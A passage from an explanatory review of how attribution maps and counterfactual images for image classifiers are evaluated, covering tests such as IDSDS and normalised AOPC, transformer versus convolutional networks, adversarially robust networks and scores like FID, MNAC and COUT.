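Grad-CAM had a clear lead before fine-tuning but was a close second afterwards, so some of its lead probably came from the network's response to unfamiliar pictures. The overall ranking changed much less, with a rank correlation of 0.89 between the scores before and after fine-tuning.

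Removing the signs halved the best method's IDSDS but improved its result under cumulative deletion. In that test, researchers normally compute the map once, for the complete photograph, and keep using it after most of the picture has been deleted. When Hesse and colleagues recomputed the map after every step, the signed values of Integrated Gradients did best there too. They suggest that signs matter most when little of the picture is missing, and that magnitudes matter most when a lot of it is.

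Two networks designed to be explainable did better than any method on the standard ResNet-50. A B-cos ResNet-50, whose calculation for a given image reduces to a weighted sum of the pixels, scored 0.314. BagNet-33, whose patch-by-patch design also did best on FunnyBirds, scored 0.797. The test suits BagNet-33 because removing a patch mostly removes only that patch's contribution. In most other networks the patches interact, and a map of single values can't fully describe those interactions.

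### Which networks are easier to explain

Hesse and colleagues call a network more correctly attributable if most attribution methods score higher on it. By that standard, VGG-16 came first, ResNet-50 second and ViT-B/16 last. The methods ranked in a fairly similar order on all three networks. On ViT-B/16, Chefer LRP and Integrated Gradients with the random baseline scored best.

They then changed one feature of the design at a time:

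- **Depth:** Scores fell steadily from ResNet-18 through ResNet-50 and ResNet-101 to ResNet-152.
- **Width:** Most methods scored lower on a ResNet-50 with wider layers.
- **Batch normalisation:** Every method scored higher on a ResNet-50 without these layers, which rescale the network's internal values using averages from the training data.
- **Bias terms:** Removing the remaining biases, constants that a layer adds whatever the input is, improved almost every method further.

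Tests on VGG networks confirmed the results for depth, batch normalisation and bias terms. Explaining the softmax probability instead of the logit lowered nearly every score on both types of network.

Across all the networks, higher accuracy tended to go with lower IDSDS. After fine-tuning, BagNet-33 classified 68.4% of ImageNet photographs correctly, compared with 76.9% for ResNet-50 and 82.7% for ViT-B/16. For the same gain in accuracy, adding depth lowered IDSDS more than adding width did. Jeanneret and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they built a transformer whose output is a sum of contributions from separate patches. It reached 75.0% on ImageNet, compared with 81.1% for DeiT-B, an ordinary transformer.

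The larger networks may also have a lower IDSDS partly because they tolerate missing patches better. Hesse and colleagues measured accuracy with the most damaging patch missing from each photograph. Accuracy fell by 27 percentage points for ResNet-18 and 26 for VGG-16, but only 23 for ResNet-50, 21 for ResNet-152 and 18 for ViT-B/16. If removing any single patch has little effect on a network, the falls in its logit may be small and close together, so minor chance differences decide their order and any map is hard to match to it. Tolerance can't be the whole explanation, because BagNet-33 lost only 13 points and had by far the highest score.

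### Checks and limits

Fine-tuning could change the network the test is meant to examine. On complete photographs, it moved the accuracy of the standard networks by between −0.7 and +1.3 percentage points. BagNet-33 gained 4.2 points, so its score applies to a noticeably different network from the original. Hesse and colleagues also compared target-class probabilities before and after fine-tuning. For ResNet-50, these differed by 0.049 on average, compared with 0.133 between the original ResNet-50 and VGG-16. The Grad-CAM maps also changed little, by 0.047 compared with 0.193 between the two architectures.

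The ranking of attribution methods also survived changes to the test:

| Change | Rank correlation with the original ranking |
|---|---|
| 4 patches instead of 16 | 0.93 |
| 64 patches instead of 16 | 0.90 |
| Random values as the fill | 0.99 |
| Blurred image as the fill | 0.96 |
| Different random seed for fine-tuning | at least 0.996 |

With 64 patches, however, most methods scored between 0 and 0.06, too close together to be useful. These checks concern the order of the methods, so they don't show whether VGG-16 would stay ahead of ViT-B/16 with another fill or patch size.

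Hesse and colleagues acknowledge several limits of IDSDS. It does not measure where the attribution falls within a patch, so a map could mark the branch beside the finch's foot instead of the foot and get the same score. Fine-tuning a ResNet-50 took about seven hours on their hardware. The test also removes only one patch at a time, so, like FunnyBirds, it can miss evidence that appears in two places. They argue that any explanation simpler than the network itself has to make this simplification.

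Using the logit also has a drawback. If a patch matters only because it keeps the sparrow logit down, removing it makes the network less sure of "finch" without lowering the finch logit. IDSDS would count that patch as unimportant.

### Normalising by the best and worst possible scores

Another way to make scores comparable is to keep the cumulative deletion test and work out which scores are possible for each network and input. Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024) developed this method in *Normalized AOPC* for text classifiers, where the features are words or parts of words instead of patches. The area over the perturbation curve (AOPC) is the average fall in the output across all deletion steps. When the most important features are deleted first, a higher AOPC is better.

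Confidence is not the only thing that distorts this score. Edin and colleagues compared two linear models with four features, all equal to 1. One has weights of 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4, and the other has weights of 0.0, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2. Both output exactly 1, and in both cases the weights are the correct explanation. Deleting the features in the correct order gives

(0.4 + 0.7 + 0.9 + 1.0) / 4 = 0.75 for the first model,

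(0.7 + 0.9 + 1.0 + 1.0) / 4 = 0.90 for the second.

The second model scores higher only because it relies on fewer features. Scores also depend on how a model combines features. The possible scores run from 0.325 to 0.6 for a model that needs just one feature from each of two pairs, and from 0.65 to 0.925 for a model that needs both features from each pair. The worst possible explanation of the model that needs both therefore scores higher than the best possible explanation of the model that needs one.

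The normalised score is

NAOPC = (AOPC − lowest) / (highest − lowest),

where the lowest and highest values come from the worst and best deletion orders for that model and input. Both linear models now get 1 for their correct explanations. In the finch example, the map scores 0.91 before doubling the logits and 0.95 afterwards, so normalisation reduces the effect of confidence without removing it. If the test tracked the logit instead of the probability, the two scores would be identical.

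Edin and colleagues applied the method to 12 language models and eight attribution methods. On a set of short Yelp reviews, the highest possible AOPC averaged about 0.3 for one model and 0.8 for another, so a score of 0.25 would be nearly perfect for the first and poor for the second. When the most important words were deleted first, the Kendall correlation between model rankings before and after normalisation ranged from 0.25 on AG News articles to 0.93 on IMDB film reviews. The rankings of attribution methods changed much less, with correlations of 0.81 to 0.99. Ordinary deletion scores were therefore mostly adequate for comparing methods on one model, but much less reliable for comparing models. Edin and colleagues found 11 studies at leading conferences that had compared scores between models.

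The main obstacle is that trying every order of N features takes N! runs. Edin and colleagues therefore used a beam search, which builds the orders one feature at a time, keeps only the B most promising, and takes about B × N² runs. Keeping five orders was enough on most datasets, but AG News needed 1,000. A beam of five would take a manageable 1,300 or so runs for a photograph split into 16 patches, but over 12 billion for the 50,176 pixels of a standard ImageNet input.

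Normalisation also does not solve the out-of-distribution problem. The best deletion order may be the one that produces the most confusing pictures, and a faithful map would then score below 1. IDSDS handles unfamiliar pictures by fine-tuning the network, but it tests only single patches, while NAOPC covers combinations.

### The disagreement over transformers

COSE and IDSDS lead to opposite conclusions about transformers. Every attribution method had a higher average COSE on transformers than on convolutional networks, but attribution methods generally had a lower IDSDS on ViT-B/16 than on ResNet-50 or VGG-16. Differences in confidence don't explain this, because doubling a network's logits makes it more confident without changing the predicted classes that COSE uses to sort its pairs or the order of the drops in output that IDSDS uses.

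COSE measures whether a map changes when it should, whereas IDSDS measures whether it ranks the patches correctly. Suppose a transformer's map covers the whole finch, follows the bird when the photograph is flipped, and moves to the background when the answer changes to "branch". The map would get a good COSE, but its IDSDS would be poor if the network relied mainly on the beak and the map was brightest on the tail.

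Transformers combine information from across the whole image, which could raise their COSE scores and lower their IDSDS scores. Daroya and colleagues credited this property for the transformers' higher COSE scores, though the advantage came mainly from sensitivity, with little overall difference in consistency. But when patches exchange information, the evidence at one position may come from elsewhere in the image, and the network can use neighbouring patches to make up for a missing one. Both effects make it harder to match a map to the results of removing single patches. This explanation fits both findings, but neither study tested it.

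The studies also used different networks and pictures. Only ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16 appear in both, and Daroya and colleagues used smaller datasets and no missing patches. Grainy maps can also raise a network's sensitivity under COSE. FunnyBirds gives another order. VGG-16 came first with Grad-CAM, Integrated Gradients and RISE, while the order of ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16 depended on the method.

Work on newer networks suggests that "transformer" is too broad a category. In *Does Explainability Transfer?*, Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) tested 13 attribution methods on ResNet-50 and seven networks that use attention. The table gives their results for Grad-CAM on four of these. Object share is the proportion of the map's total that falls inside the object's exact outline, and a random map would score 0.18. Lower max-sensitivity is better.

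| Network | Type of attention | Object share | Max-sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | none | 0.58 | 0.27 |
| ViT-B/16 | across the whole image | 0.56 | 1.94 |
| Swin-B | within small windows | 0.51 | 0.20 |
| EfficientViT-B2 | linear, a cheaper approximation | 0.27 | 1.70 |

Under small amounts of noise, Swin-B's maps were as steady as ResNet-50's, while ViT-B/16's changed far more. On EfficientViT-B2, Grad-CAM mostly missed the object. Nishankar and colleagues traced this to the network's last feature map, which is much flatter than Swin's. The networks ranged from about 9 million to 88 million parameters, so size may explain some of the differences.

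They also ranked the methods by how often the brightest pixel fell inside a box around the object. The rankings from different networks had an average correlation of only 0.35. This doesn't contradict the fairly stable rankings under IDSDS, because a network may rely on the background, and a random pixel landed in the box about 60% of the time. Their main faithfulness score, which correlates a map's values with changes in the output, couldn't separate the methods, with averages from −0.07 to 0.09. Removing the signs from every map before scoring may have contributed, given how this affected Integrated Gradients under IDSDS.

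In *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, Jia, Zhao and Li (2026) trained networks to recognise defect patterns on maps of silicon wafers and paired each network with an explanation method that suits its structure. A transformer, ViT-Tiny, scored best in their initial comparison. It had a deletion area of 0.211 (lower is better) with Attention Rollout, which multiplies the attention weights of successive layers. Swin-Tiny and two convolutional networks, all with Grad-CAM, had areas between 0.432 and 0.525. ViT-Tiny was also the least accurate of the four, so a difference in confidence could have affected the comparison.

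To check how much of the gap came from the attribution methods, Jia and colleagues ran RISE on all four networks. The areas all fell to about 0.1, which suggests that most of the gap came from Grad-CAM rather than the networks. They then repeated the original comparison with a blurred fill instead of zeros, and the order of the networks reversed.

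## Whether adversarially robust networks give better explanations

Two networks can share an architecture and differ only in their training. An ordinary network will often change its answer when someone deliberately alters a picture in a way too small for a person to see. The usual defence is adversarial training. At each training step, software searches for the small change, within a set limit, that most increases the network's error, then trains the network on the altered picture. The resulting network is adversarially robust, at least to changes of that kind and size, but it is usually less accurate on ordinary photographs.

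An adversarially robust network's plain gradient maps look much better than an ordinary network's. They often show the outline of the object in the image, such as a dog or a lizard, while the ordinary network's maps are mostly speckle. Whether the robust network's maps are also better explanations depends heavily on the score used.

### Why the gradient maps look cleaner

Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, explained the effect with a linear model. Let x be the image and z a list of weights, one per pixel. The model answers "finch" if the weighted sum x·z is positive and "sparrow" if it is negative. The smallest change that flips the answer has length

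ρ(x) = |x·z| / ‖z‖ = ‖x‖ × |cos δ|,

where δ is the angle between the image and the weights. The gradient map of a linear model is simply its weights. For a given image, the model is therefore hardest to fool when its map has the same pattern as the image. Etmann and colleagues call the middle expression the alignment of the map with the image.

For an image of two pixels with values 3 and 4, a model with weights of 3 and 4 has a distance of 25/5, or 5, and its map is a copy of the image. A model with weights of 4 and −2 has a distance of 4/4.47, or 0.89, and its map looks nothing like the image. Both maps are exactly right because each lists the weights its model uses, so in the linear case the clean map is no more faithful than the messy one.

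The connection is weaker in real networks, because they are not linear. Etmann and colleagues tested it on 16 small MNIST networks and a series of ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet. They made these networks robust by penalising large gradients during training instead of using adversarial training. Median alignment rose with median robustness on ImageNet, and on MNIST it rose and then levelled off. Within a single network, the MNIST images whose predictions were hardest to change also had the best-aligned maps. There was no visible correlation on ImageNet, so a clean map of one photograph doesn't show that its prediction is hard to change.

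Srinivas and Bordt (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, offer another explanation. Some small changes to a photograph keep it realistic, and others do not. If a network is more robust to the unrealistic changes than to the realistic ones, its gradient mostly points in realistic directions, so it looks like part of a picture. Srinivas and Bordt also identify a regime of excessive robustness, so more robustness does not always improve the maps or accuracy.

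The type of attack used in training also affects the maps. Most adversarial training limits how far each pixel can change, and the smallest per-pixel change that flips a linear model is |x·z| divided by the sum of the weights' absolute values. For the same two-pixel image, weights of 3 and 4 give 25/7, or 3.6, while weights of 0 and 5 give 20/5, or 4. The model that ignores one pixel is therefore more robust under this limit, although it was less robust when the limit applied to the overall length of the change (4 against 5). Training against per-pixel attacks thus favours maps with many values near zero.

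*Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (Lunk, Garreau and colleagues, 2026) proved a version of this for two-layer ReLU networks under a close variant of adversarial training. In experiments with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, adversarial training made the gradients sparser, even when the limit on the perturbation was so small that accuracy hardly fell. Training against attacks that limit the perturbation's overall length did not make the gradients sparser by one standard measure. The empty background in a robust network's map thus partly results from the attack its developers chose for training.

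### Using an attack as the explanation

When someone attacks an ordinary network, the change usually looks like static and tells a viewer nothing. Woods, Chen and Teuscher (2019), in *Adversarial Explanations for Understanding Image Classification Decisions and Improved Neural Network Robustness*, found that attacks on a sufficiently robust network draw recognisable features instead. They use the altered picture itself as the explanation:

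1. Choose a class, such as "truck", and a limit on the size of the change.
2. Alter the pixels slightly in the direction that raises the probability of "truck" fastest, and repeat.
3. Whenever the total change exceeds the limit, shrink it before continuing.
4. Show the original, the altered picture, the difference between them and the new probabilities.

The altered picture doesn't have to reach the named class, because the procedure fixes the size of the change and not the outcome. (Methods that edit images with a generative model can do without a robust network, because the generative model keeps the edits realistic.)

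Altering a photograph of a sandwich to make the network favour "donut" opened a hole at a wrinkle in the bun, and altering it to favour "horse" added legs and turned a textured patch into a saddle. Another network had mistaken a truck for a car. The explanation for "truck" added a gap between the cab and the trailer, and the probability of "truck" then rose sharply. Grad-CAM maps can't show that a feature is missing in this way. For a picture of a cat, Grad-CAM also gave nearly the same map for "cat" and "truck", while the pictures altered towards each class were clearly different.

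The altered pictures still need interpretation. When Woods and colleagues pushed the cat picture further towards "cat", the body became darker and the face almost disappeared, so they concluded that the face had counted against "cat". Restoring only the face and running the network again would test this conclusion. They also argued that Grad-CAM and LIME are unreliable because an attack on a chest X-ray network changed pixels outside the regions that both methods had highlighted. But an attack, like c-Eval, finds the pixels that affect the output most when changed, which need not be the ones that contributed most to the answer.

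To compare networks, Woods and colleagues plotted accuracy against the size of the attack. They measured size as the root-mean-square change per pixel, on a scale where 0 is no change and 1 is the change from an all-black picture to an all-white one. The accuracy-robustness area (ARA) is the area between this curve and the accuracy of a naive guess. If accuracy falls roughly in a straight line, the area is close to a triangle:

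ARA ≈ ½ × S × (A − N),

where S is the attack size at which the network does no better than guessing, A is its accuracy on unaltered pictures and N is the accuracy of guessing. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so N is 0.1. The table compares an adversarially trained network from another group with a ResNet-44 that Woods and colleagues trained with an additional penalty on large gradients.

| Network | A | S | Triangle | Measured ARA |
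|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained ResNet-50 | 0.909 | 0.03 | ½ × 0.03 × 0.809 = 0.0121 | 0.0124 |
| ResNet-44 with gradient penalty | 0.684 | 0.07 | ½ × 0.07 × 0.584 = 0.0204 | 0.0197 |

The second network has the larger area even though it misclassifies nearly a third of ordinary pictures. It is more accurate than the first only when the attack size exceeds about 0.013, a change people generally can't see.

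ARA scores the network, not its explanations, because it is calculated only from predictions and attack sizes. It would be the same whether the attribution method was excellent or useless. Woods and colleagues themselves found that ARA did not indicate the quality of their altered pictures. One reason is that some classes, such as cars and trucks, are easy to confuse. A network may learn much more about what both look like, yet a small change to a picture may still switch its prediction from one to the other.

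They therefore added a second version, which measures the change needed to lower the probability of the correct class to that of a random guess. When they greatly strengthened the gradient penalty on one network, the ordinary ARA rose only from 0.0083 to 0.0110, while the second version rose from 0.0135 to 0.0347. The altered pictures became clearer, but accuracy fell from 84.5% to 56.5%. The second version may track clarity better, but its calculation doesn't examine an explanation either.

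### Twelve networks and four tests

Nourelahi, Kotthoff and colleagues (2022), in *How explainable are adversarially-robust CNNs?*, compared saliency maps from 12 convolutional networks trained on ImageNet. Ten were ordinary and adversarially trained versions of five architectures: AlexNet, GoogLeNet, ResNet-50, DenseNet-161 and MobileNet-v2. The other two were ResNet-50s trained with AdvProp, which mixes ordinary and adversarial pictures.

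The nine attribution methods fell into three groups. The first was gradient-based and contained the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and SHAP, which estimates a pixel's average effect over many combinations of present and missing pixels. The second contained Grad-CAM and its predecessor, CAM. The third contained LIME, RISE and two methods that search for the mask with the greatest effect on the output.

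Two of the four tests were deletion and insertion, and the other two compared the map with a box that a person had drawn around the object. The pointing game checks whether the map's brightest pixel lies inside the box. The localisation test draws a second box around the bright part of the map and checks whether the two boxes overlap by more than half of their combined area. The table shows which type of network did better on 2,000 photographs that both networks in a pair classified correctly.

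| Test | Gradient-based | CAM and Grad-CAM | Masking methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointing game | robust | no clear difference | no clear difference |
| Localisation | robust | no clear difference | no clear difference |
| Deletion | robust | robust | robust |
| Insertion | ordinary | ordinary | ordinary |

For every group of methods, the robust network scored better than the ordinary one on deletion and worse on insertion. This is probably because it was less confident. Its average probability was 0.56, compared with 0.89 for the ordinary ResNet-50. If its probability were 63% of the ordinary network's at every step of both tests, the area under each curve would be 37% smaller, even if the two networks' maps were identical. A smaller area counts as better in deletion and worse in insertion.

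The measurements fit this explanation. A network's average confidence had a rank correlation of 0.88 with its average deletion area, and the correlation across individual images was 0.78. In one photograph of a pay phone, the ordinary and robust GoogLeNets had similar CAM maps, but the robust network's map scored better on deletion and the ordinary network's scored better on insertion. Nourelahi and colleagues advise against using either test to compare networks with different levels of confidence.

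That leaves the two box tests, in which robust networks did better only with gradient-based maps. Similarly, the 1-Lipschitz networks of Fel and colleagues improved plain gradient maps far more than Grad-CAM maps. Box tests also assume that the network used the object. A faithful map of the network that recognises finches by their lichen would fail both tests, so the advantage of robust networks is better evidence that their maps are plausible than that they are faithful.

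Changing the attribution method may also improve explanations with less loss of accuracy than changing the network. Averaged over the ten paired networks, Grad-CAM located 62% of objects and the plain gradient 47%. Adversarial training cut the ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet from 76% to 56%. The two AdvProp networks, however, reached 77%, and their results on the box tests fell between those of the ordinary and robust networks.

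### Adding the map to the image

Nielsen, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *EvalAttAI*, designed a test to avoid the conflict between deletion and insertion. Instead of removing pixels, it adds a faint copy of the saliency map to the image and repeats:

xₛ₊₁ = xₛ + 0.1 × a,

where xₛ is the image after s steps and a is the map. The network classifies the altered images after each step. The faster its accuracy falls, compared with its accuracy after adding random noise instead, the better the map's score.

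They tested six attribution methods on CIFAR-10 and three medical datasets of colon tissue, skin and blood cell images. The three networks were an ordinary ResNet-18, a ResNet-18 trained on noisy images, and a Bayesian network, which uses a range of possible values for each weight and passes the resulting uncertainty through every layer. The table shows how the methods ranked for the ordinary network on CIFAR-10.

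| Method | Deletion | Insertion | EvalAttAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Plain gradient | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Gradient times input | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1 | 6 | 4 |
| Guided Backprop | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Grad-CAM | 6 | 1 | 6 |

Grad-CAM ranked last in deletion and first in insertion, while Integrated Gradients ranked first in deletion and last in insertion. Nielsen and colleagues computed Grad-CAM at the first convolutional layer instead of the last, so its results may not apply to the usual version. Under EvalAttAI, only SmoothGrad and the plain gradient consistently beat random noise. No network had a general advantage across methods and datasets, but the Bayesian one did best when paired with the plain gradient.

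Like the small-change test of Nieradzik and colleagues, EvalAttAI favours gradient maps by design, because a small step along the gradient changes the output more than any other step of the same length. Consider a linear model with weights of 4 and 1 and an image with pixel values of 1 and 4. Each pixel contributes 4 to the output of 8, and Integrated Gradients with a black baseline correctly assigns 4 to each. A step of length 1 changes the output by 3.54 along that map and by 4.12 along the gradient, so EvalAttAI would score the gradient above the correct map. Nielsen and colleagues expected the plain gradient to do best because it works directly on the trained network, and they took the result as a reason to recommend it.

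The direction of the perturbation also affects the score. Adding the gradient of the "finch" logit to a finch photograph raises the network's confidence in "finch", so accuracy should not fall. Accuracy falls if the added map is instead the gradient of the network's error, which points the other way. A map that correctly marks the evidence for the right answer could therefore get a poor score.

The test also puts adversarially robust networks at a disadvantage. Adversarial training aims to make a network keep its answer after small, deliberately chosen changes, while EvalAttAI rewards maps that change the answer in small steps. Comparing the result with random noise only partly corrects for this, because an ordinary network can tolerate random noise fairly well and still fail after a deliberate change of the same size. The robust ResNet in this experiment was also trained on random noise,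 not attacks. The lack of a general advantage is therefore useful evidence about noise training and Bayesian networks, but weak evidence about adversarial training.

### Which claims have held up

There is now good theoretical and experimental evidence that robust networks have cleaner gradient maps, and pixel-removal tests give some evidence that those maps are more faithful. *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (2021) trains new networks on pictures that keep only the highest-ranked or only the lowest-ranked pixels. The gradients of robust networks separated useful pixels from useless ones much better than those of ordinary networks, and a larger attack limit in training widened the gap. However, this test shares ROAR's weaknesses, including a possible bias towards maps whose bright pixels are close together, as they often are in maps from robust networks.

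*Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi, 2026) used ROAD, which doesn't retrain the network. A higher ROAD score is better. The table shows how adversarial training changed the results for the plain gradient. ImageNette is a set of ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes. Sparsity is higher when fewer pixels hold most of the attribution. Relative output stability divides the change in the map by the change in the logits, so lower is better.

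| Dataset | Accuracy | Sparsity | Relative output stability | ROAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 89.9% → 79.9% | 0.54 → 0.74 | 11.03 → 13.12 | 0.22 → 0.21 |
| CIFAR-10 | 90.9% → 80.5% | 0.49 → 0.68 | 2.33 → 2.55 | 0.20 → 0.23 |
| ImageNette | 96.3% → 70.8% | 0.51 → 0.53 | 2.74 → 2.88 | 0.13 → 0.13 |

The ROAD scores hardly changed. Those for Integrated Gradients rose more on two datasets, from 0.42 to 0.49 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.33 to 0.40 on ImageNette, but fell from 0.32 to 0.31 on Fashion-MNIST. These gains are hard to attribute to the maps, since a robust network may lose accuracy sooner when pixels are removed.

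Robust networks' maps also changed less when Bhusal and colleagues added random noise to the picture, yet relative output stability, which divides the change in the map by the change in the logits, became worse on all three datasets. The researchers read this as a sign that the maps can change while the logits barely do. A less worrying possibility is that the ratio rose because adversarial training makes the logits change less. A smaller divisor gives a larger ratio even if the map has become steadier. Adding a layer that blurs the network's internal feature maps lowered the ratio again, with little effect on sparsity.

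Human ratings differed between the networks much more than ROAD scores did. Bhusal and colleagues showed 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision plain gradient maps for 20 images from Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. The students rated from 1 to 5 whether each map gave enough information to understand the decision. The average rating was 2.08 for ordinary networks, 2.99 for adversarially trained ones, and 3.33 with the blurring layer. The average rating for trust in the classification rose from 2.02 to 3.08 with adversarial training, although the robust networks were about ten percentage points less accurate on ordinary pictures from both datasets.

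The evidence does not support the stronger claim that a robust network relies on the right features. *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models* (2026) points out that a very stable map can still mark a misleading region, and adds a training objective that pushes the maps towards the intended region. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) examined networks trained with guidance about their explanations and selected for robustness to misleading shortcuts, which is a different property from adversarial robustness. The selected networks did not automatically have more plausible maps, and networks with more plausible maps did not necessarily rely less on the shortcut. If the finch network were trained with such guidance, its map could move from the lichen to the beak while its predictions still depended on the lichen.

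*Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) notes that adversarial training often makes image features easier for people to interpret, but can make explanations less faithful for other kinds of data.

The best argument for robust networks, made by Woods and colleagues, is that their gradients can show what would have to change in an image for the network to give a different answer. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports that the gradients of 1-Lipschitz networks trained with a suitable objective point towards the closest real example of another class. This helps explain why a network answered finch and not sparrow, but only for the network that produced the gradient. A hospital that keeps its more accurate ordinary network can't use a robust network's clear gradients to explain the ordinary network's diagnoses, because the two may rely on different parts of the scan.

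## Scoring counterfactual images

When the explanation is an edited image, a tester has to score the edit on whether it changed the network's prediction and whether a viewer can learn anything about the network from it.

### Why the smallest edit explains nothing

Let x be the original image, x′ the edited one, f the network, k the target class and d a distance between images. The usual objective is

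minimise d(x, x′) + λ × L(f(x′), k),

where the loss L is small when the network assigns x′ to class k, and λ sets how much reaching the class matters compared with staying close. Boreiko, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Sparse Visual Counterfactual Explanations in Image Space*, use a version that is easier to interpret. They fix a budget ε and look for the image within that distance that the network most confidently assigns to the target:

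maximise log P(k | x′), with d(x, x′) ≤ ε.

The first objective comes from work on data with few features, such as loan applications. On photographs, solving it directly produces an adversarial change. For example, a linear network might give a colour photograph a finch logit 4 above its sparrow logit. The photograph has 150,528 values between 0 and 1, and each affects the gap with a weight of +0.01 or −0.01. The shortest edit that closes the gap has an L2 length of 1.03 and moves every value by 0.0027, which is less than one of the 255 steps between black and white in an ordinary image file. Painting a sparrow's streaks on the finch's breast might close the gap by changing 5,000 values by 0.3 each, but that edit has a length of 21, so it scores worse on the objective than the invisible one.

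Researchers disagree about whether counterfactuals and adversarial examples differ in principle. *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues, 2026) traces the argument to the 2017 paper that proposed the first objective. That paper suggested two differences: adversarial changes are small and scattered, and they produce images that could not occur in reality. The second difference no longer holds, because generative models can produce realistic images that fool a network without showing the target class. Developers keep edits readable by explaining an adversarially robust network, by restricting the search to images that a generative model can produce, or by choosing a different distance.

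### What each score rewards

The flip rate doesn't measure what an edit looks like, so invisible adversarial changes can score 100%. *On Quantitative Evaluations of Counterfactuals* (Hvilshøj, Iosifidis and Assent, 2021) gives the usual definition in words, but its printed formula counts every edit that changes the answer. Under that formula, an edit meant to turn a finch into a "sparrow" would count as a success even if the answer became "jigsaw puzzle".

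Pixel distance is usually measured as L2 or as L1, the sum of the absolute differences. The invisible change scores better on both. In the linear example, its L1 distance is 400, compared with 1,500 for the painted streaks. LPIPS, a perceptual distance, runs both pictures through a trained network and compares the network's internal activations patch by patch. It matches human perception better than pixel distance does, but a change too faint to see often barely changes the activations, so its LPIPS distance is also small.

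COUT, short for counterfactual transition, measures whether a few heavily changed pixels account for the new answer. Software copies pixels from the edited image into the original, most heavily changed first, and tracks the probabilities of both classes:

COUT = (area under the target-class curve) − (area under the original-class curve).

COUT ranges from −1 to 1, and higher is better. A small square of meaningless pattern, computed to fool the network, would score very well. If the square covers 5% of the picture and steadily raises the target class's probability from 0.05 to 0.95, while the original class's probability falls by the same amount, COUT is about 0.86.

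For photographs of faces, researchers also count attributes. Each picture in the CelebA collection has 40 yes-or-no labels, such as smiling, blond hair and heavy makeup. A separate classifier predicts them before and after the edit, and the score is the mean number of attributes changed (MNAC):

MNAC = average over images of Σ 1[oₐ(x) ≠ oₐ(x′)],

where oₐ is the prediction for attribute a, and the bracket counts 1 if the two predictions differ. Low is good. An adversarial change aimed at one network may leave the separate classifier's predictions alone and score 0, which beats an edit that removes a smile and nothing else. Changes that none of the labels cover, such as a new background, cost nothing.

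The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) measures realism. A network, usually Inception v3, turns every image into a list of features, and FID compares their means (μ) and covariances (Σ) for the originals and the edited images:

FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½),

where tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. Low is good. Untouched originals score exactly 0, so FID favours edits that do almost nothing. The split version, sFID, makes counterfactuals from one half of the images and compares them with the originals in the other half. Returning the originals then no longer gives zero, but it still gives about the best score real photographs can get, and an invisible change does nearly as well. Both versions compare whole sets of images, so a method could also score well by returning an unrelated photograph for each input.

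A high flip rate and a short distance don't rule out an adversarial change. Zaher and colleagues compared five methods that search with a generative model, using a classifier of animal faces. REVISE, an older method, had the highest flip rate (98%) and the shortest L2 distance (0.73, compared with 1.14 for Zaher and colleagues' own method). But the researchers judged every REVISE image in their published comparison to be adversarial.

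They also recomputed FID and LPIPS with features from adversarially robust networks, which are less affected by adversarial changes to an image. FID rose from 8.3 to 9.1 for their method and from 12.7 to 28.3 for the runner-up. The ranking stayed the same except that the bottom two methods swapped places. The robust scores may also favour their method, because it uses robust features to choose its edits, although the researchers used a different robust network for at least some of the scoring.

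### Testing the scores on three methods

Hvilshøj and colleagues tested which scores could tell apart three methods that produce clearly different counterfactuals. The first adjusts the pixels by gradient descent and makes small, noisy changes. The second also pulls the image towards a typical example of the target class, but its pictures looked little better. The third, which the same researchers had developed, makes larger, more realistic changes using an invertible neural network that both classifies and generates images.

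They also proposed an oracle score, the share of counterfactuals for which a separately trained classifier predicts the same class as the network being explained. Adversarial changes tend to be specific to one network, so they should score poorly. The table shows results for MNIST digits and for faces with or without makeup (CelebA-HQ), with distance measured as L1 plus L2.

| Method | MNIST distance | MNIST FID | MNIST oracle | Faces distance | Faces FID | Faces oracle |
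|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel gradient | 16 | 50 | 73% | 147 | 206 | 83% |
| Pull towards target class | 43 | 308 | 38% | 344 | 484 | 33% |
| Invertible network | 99 | 91 | 93% | 684 | 98 | 90% |

The noisy pixel changes ranked first by distance on both datasets. They also ranked first by FID on the digits, but the invertible network ranked first on the faces. The oracle score was the only measure that ranked the invertible network first on both datasets.

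Two other realism scores, IM1 and IM2, rely on autoencoders, networks that compress an image and rebuild it. IM1 divides the error of an autoencoder trained on the target class by the error of one trained on the original class. IM2 measures how much the target-class autoencoder's output differs from that of one trained on all classes. On faces, all three methods had nearly the same IM1 (0.98 to 1.03). On digits, IM2 was better for an almost black image than for a readable eight, presumably because the black image contained so little to rebuild.

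IM2 also depends on how pixel values are scaled. When Hvilshøj and colleagues changed the range from [−0.5, 0.5] to [0, 1] and retrained the scoring networks, the invertible network's score on the same counterfactuals rose from 0.0017 to 0.0147. They also found two published papers whose IM2 scores differed by about a factor of ten, probably in part because of scaling.

Realism scores may not agree with each other either. In *Does Target Class Matter?*, Kareem, Bosman and colleagues compared IM1 with a score based on structural similarity to training images of the target class. The rank correlation was 0.01 on MNIST and −0.07 on CIFAR-10.

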